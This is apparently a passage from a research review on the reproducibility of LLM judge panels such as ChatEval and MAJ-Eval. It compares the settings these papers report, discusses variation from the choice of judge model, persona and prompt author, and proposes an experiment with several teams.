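The individual differences are uncertain because the samples are small. If the two models' scores correlated at 0.5 with each other, the gap between 0.36 and 0.20 on the 70 storybook questions would have p ≈ 0.17, and the gap between 0.34 and 0.20 on the 102 medical summaries would have p ≈ 0.14. On the same assumption, the reversal between GPT-4 and Qwen would have p ≈ 0.05, but that figure overstates the evidence because the reversal was picked out after the results were known.

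Personas may not be the main cause either. G-Eval has none, and its correlation on medical summaries varied as much between models as ChatEval's, from 0.20 to 0.34, though on storybooks it varied much less. The template's empty slot for a second answer may also have disrupted some models more than others. The personas, moreover, came from news summarization. The reruns show that ChatEval's results did not carry over in this setup, but not that the roles were responsible.

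Changing the judge model can also change many verdicts while barely moving the average. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* replaced the GPT-4.1 judge with a Gemini model, the total changed by only 0.18 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of the questions, about twice the rate between two runs of GPT-4.1. A Claude judge lowered the total by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of the outcomes.

### Settings that a study should report

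Another team needs much more than the personas to repeat an experiment with a panel. The table compares what the original ChatEval paper provides, supplemented in places from the 2024 version, with what the 2025 MAJ-Eval paper provides. The last column gives examples from other systems and is not a full list of what they publish.

| Setting | ChatEval | MAJ-Eval | Examples from other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
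| Persona or role text | All five descriptions, but not clearly which ones formed the main panel | One sample persona per group, for one version of each panel | DEBATE and CourtEval print their role instructions |
| Number of agents | Two in the main text, three in a 2024 footnote | Names of the groups, but not the size of each | MADISSE: four |
| Speaking order | Fixed turns | A coordinator picks the next speaker | MADISSE: arguments in shuffled order |
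| Rounds | Two | A turn limit, without its value | MADISSE: up to three |
| Aggregation | Majority vote or average | Average of the group averages | DEBATE: the Scorer's last score |
| Dimensions and scale | Full template for comparing answers, but not for scoring dialogue | Task descriptions, definitions of the human dimensions, five-point scale for the baselines | DEBATE: definition and steps for coherence |
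| Model version | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, without dates | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B | DEBATE: November 2023 versions |
| Temperature | 0 | 1.0 for Claude, 0.6 for Qwen | *Beyond Consensus*: 0 |

Chan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make ChatEval reproducible, but the missing details limit how much this helps. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4, and a team that picks another version or another pair of personas is running a different panel. This may be one reason Kim and colleagues got a lower correlation than the original when they reran ChatEval on Topical-Chat. A company can also withdraw a hosted model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. MADISSE avoids this problem because it uses Llama 3 70B, an open model that researchers can store.

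The software that calls the model also belongs on the list. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same prompts directly and through an agent program, which sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. With direct calls, 99.8% of coherence scores stayed the same in a second run, compared with 68.4% through the agent program. Debating panels usually run inside this kind of software, so a stability test on a single direct call may not apply to them.

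Organizers of shared tasks can require such details. According to the *Report on the 1st Workshop on Large Language Model for Evaluation* (2024), entrants in a 2024 challenge on judging search results had to submit their exact prompts along with their labels, and could also state the model and its parameters.

### An experiment with several teams

Reporting every setting makes a panel repeatable, but measuring reproducibility would require several teams to design panels independently. Each team would receive the same task description, texts and model, write its own personas, and run its panel several times. Nobody appears to have done this with debating panels.

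The analysis would separate two sources of variation. Suppose each team runs its panel m times and calculates the correlation with human ratings each time. If σ_run² is the variance between runs of one panel and σ_team² the variance that comes from the teams' designs, the average results of the teams have variance

σ_team² + σ_run²/m.

Researchers can estimate σ_run² from the repeated runs and subtract its share to find σ_team². If σ_team is much larger than σ_run, the choice of personas matters more than chance variation between runs.

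At temperature 0, however, σ_run may be so small that any difference between teams looks large by comparison. It is more useful to compare the differences between teams with the gains that papers report. DEBATE's average correlation on SummEval was 0.064 higher than G-Eval's with GPT-4. If panels written by different teams typically differed by 0.05 in correlation, a good part of a lead of that size could come from luck in writing the roles.

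The teams should also compare their scores text by text, since two sets of scores can match human ratings equally well and still disagree with each other. Two further conditions would help explain the results. In one, each team would write a list of criteria without any characters. In the other, MAJ-Eval would build panels from different sets of papers. If those panels differed as much as the hand-written ones, extracting personas from papers would not have solved the problem that Chen and colleagues describe.

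The closest evidence comes from search evaluation and involves neither evaluator personas nor debate. *A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 challenge in which eight teams, including the organizers, submitted 42 sets of labels rating how well passages answer search queries, from 0 to 3. Agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.060 to 0.286. One team ran the same prompt three times and got kappas of 0.1874, 0.1877 and 0.1880.

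Much of the wide range comes from differences in models and training. A fairer comparison includes only the seven designs listed as using Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning or a trained classifier. Their kappas ranged from 0.183 to 0.245. The team with the highest kappa also used the larger 70B model in related entries, but excluding that design leaves a range of 0.183 to 0.209, which is still more than 40 times as wide as the range between the repeated runs. The designs were not fully independent, since several teams in the challenge started from the same published prompt.

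The teams' conclusions about search systems were much more similar than their labels. Across all 42 sets, the system rankings had a Kendall correlation between 0.83 and 0.95 with the ranking based on human labels. Of the seven Llama designs, the one with the lowest kappa had the highest ranking correlation, at 0.948. Differently designed judges may therefore agree on how systems rank but disagree about individual texts, so whether a result is reproducible depends on its purpose.

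Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, came closer to using prompts by independent authors. They asked 15 researchers and 15 language models to write prompts for the same three tasks, following the same guidelines. Twelve prompts from each group were usable. The table shows the mean, followed by the standard deviation, of GPT-4o's agreement with human labels across each group's prompts.

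| Task | Prompts by researchers | Prompts by models |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not (κ) | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
| Relevance from 0 to 3 (κ) | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| More relevant of two passages (share correct) | 0.58 ± 0.37 | 0.85 ± less than 0.03 |

On two of the tasks, the result depended heavily on which researcher wrote the prompt. A few broken prompts could explain much of this. If a third of the researchers' prompts for comparing passages had failed completely and the rest had scored 0.85, the mean would be 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.40, close to the actual figures. On the third task, which used a scale from 0 to 3, the choice of researcher made almost no difference. Arabzadeh and Clarke call this task the most sensitive of the three, which is true for some of their results with smaller models but not for GPT-4o.

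The study did not repeat its runs, so it can't compare the spread between prompt authors with the spread between runs. It does suggest that in an experiment with panels, the teams should first check that every agent understands the task and returns a valid score. Otherwise, the experiment might measure how often people write faulty prompts instead of how much their ideas of a good judge differ.
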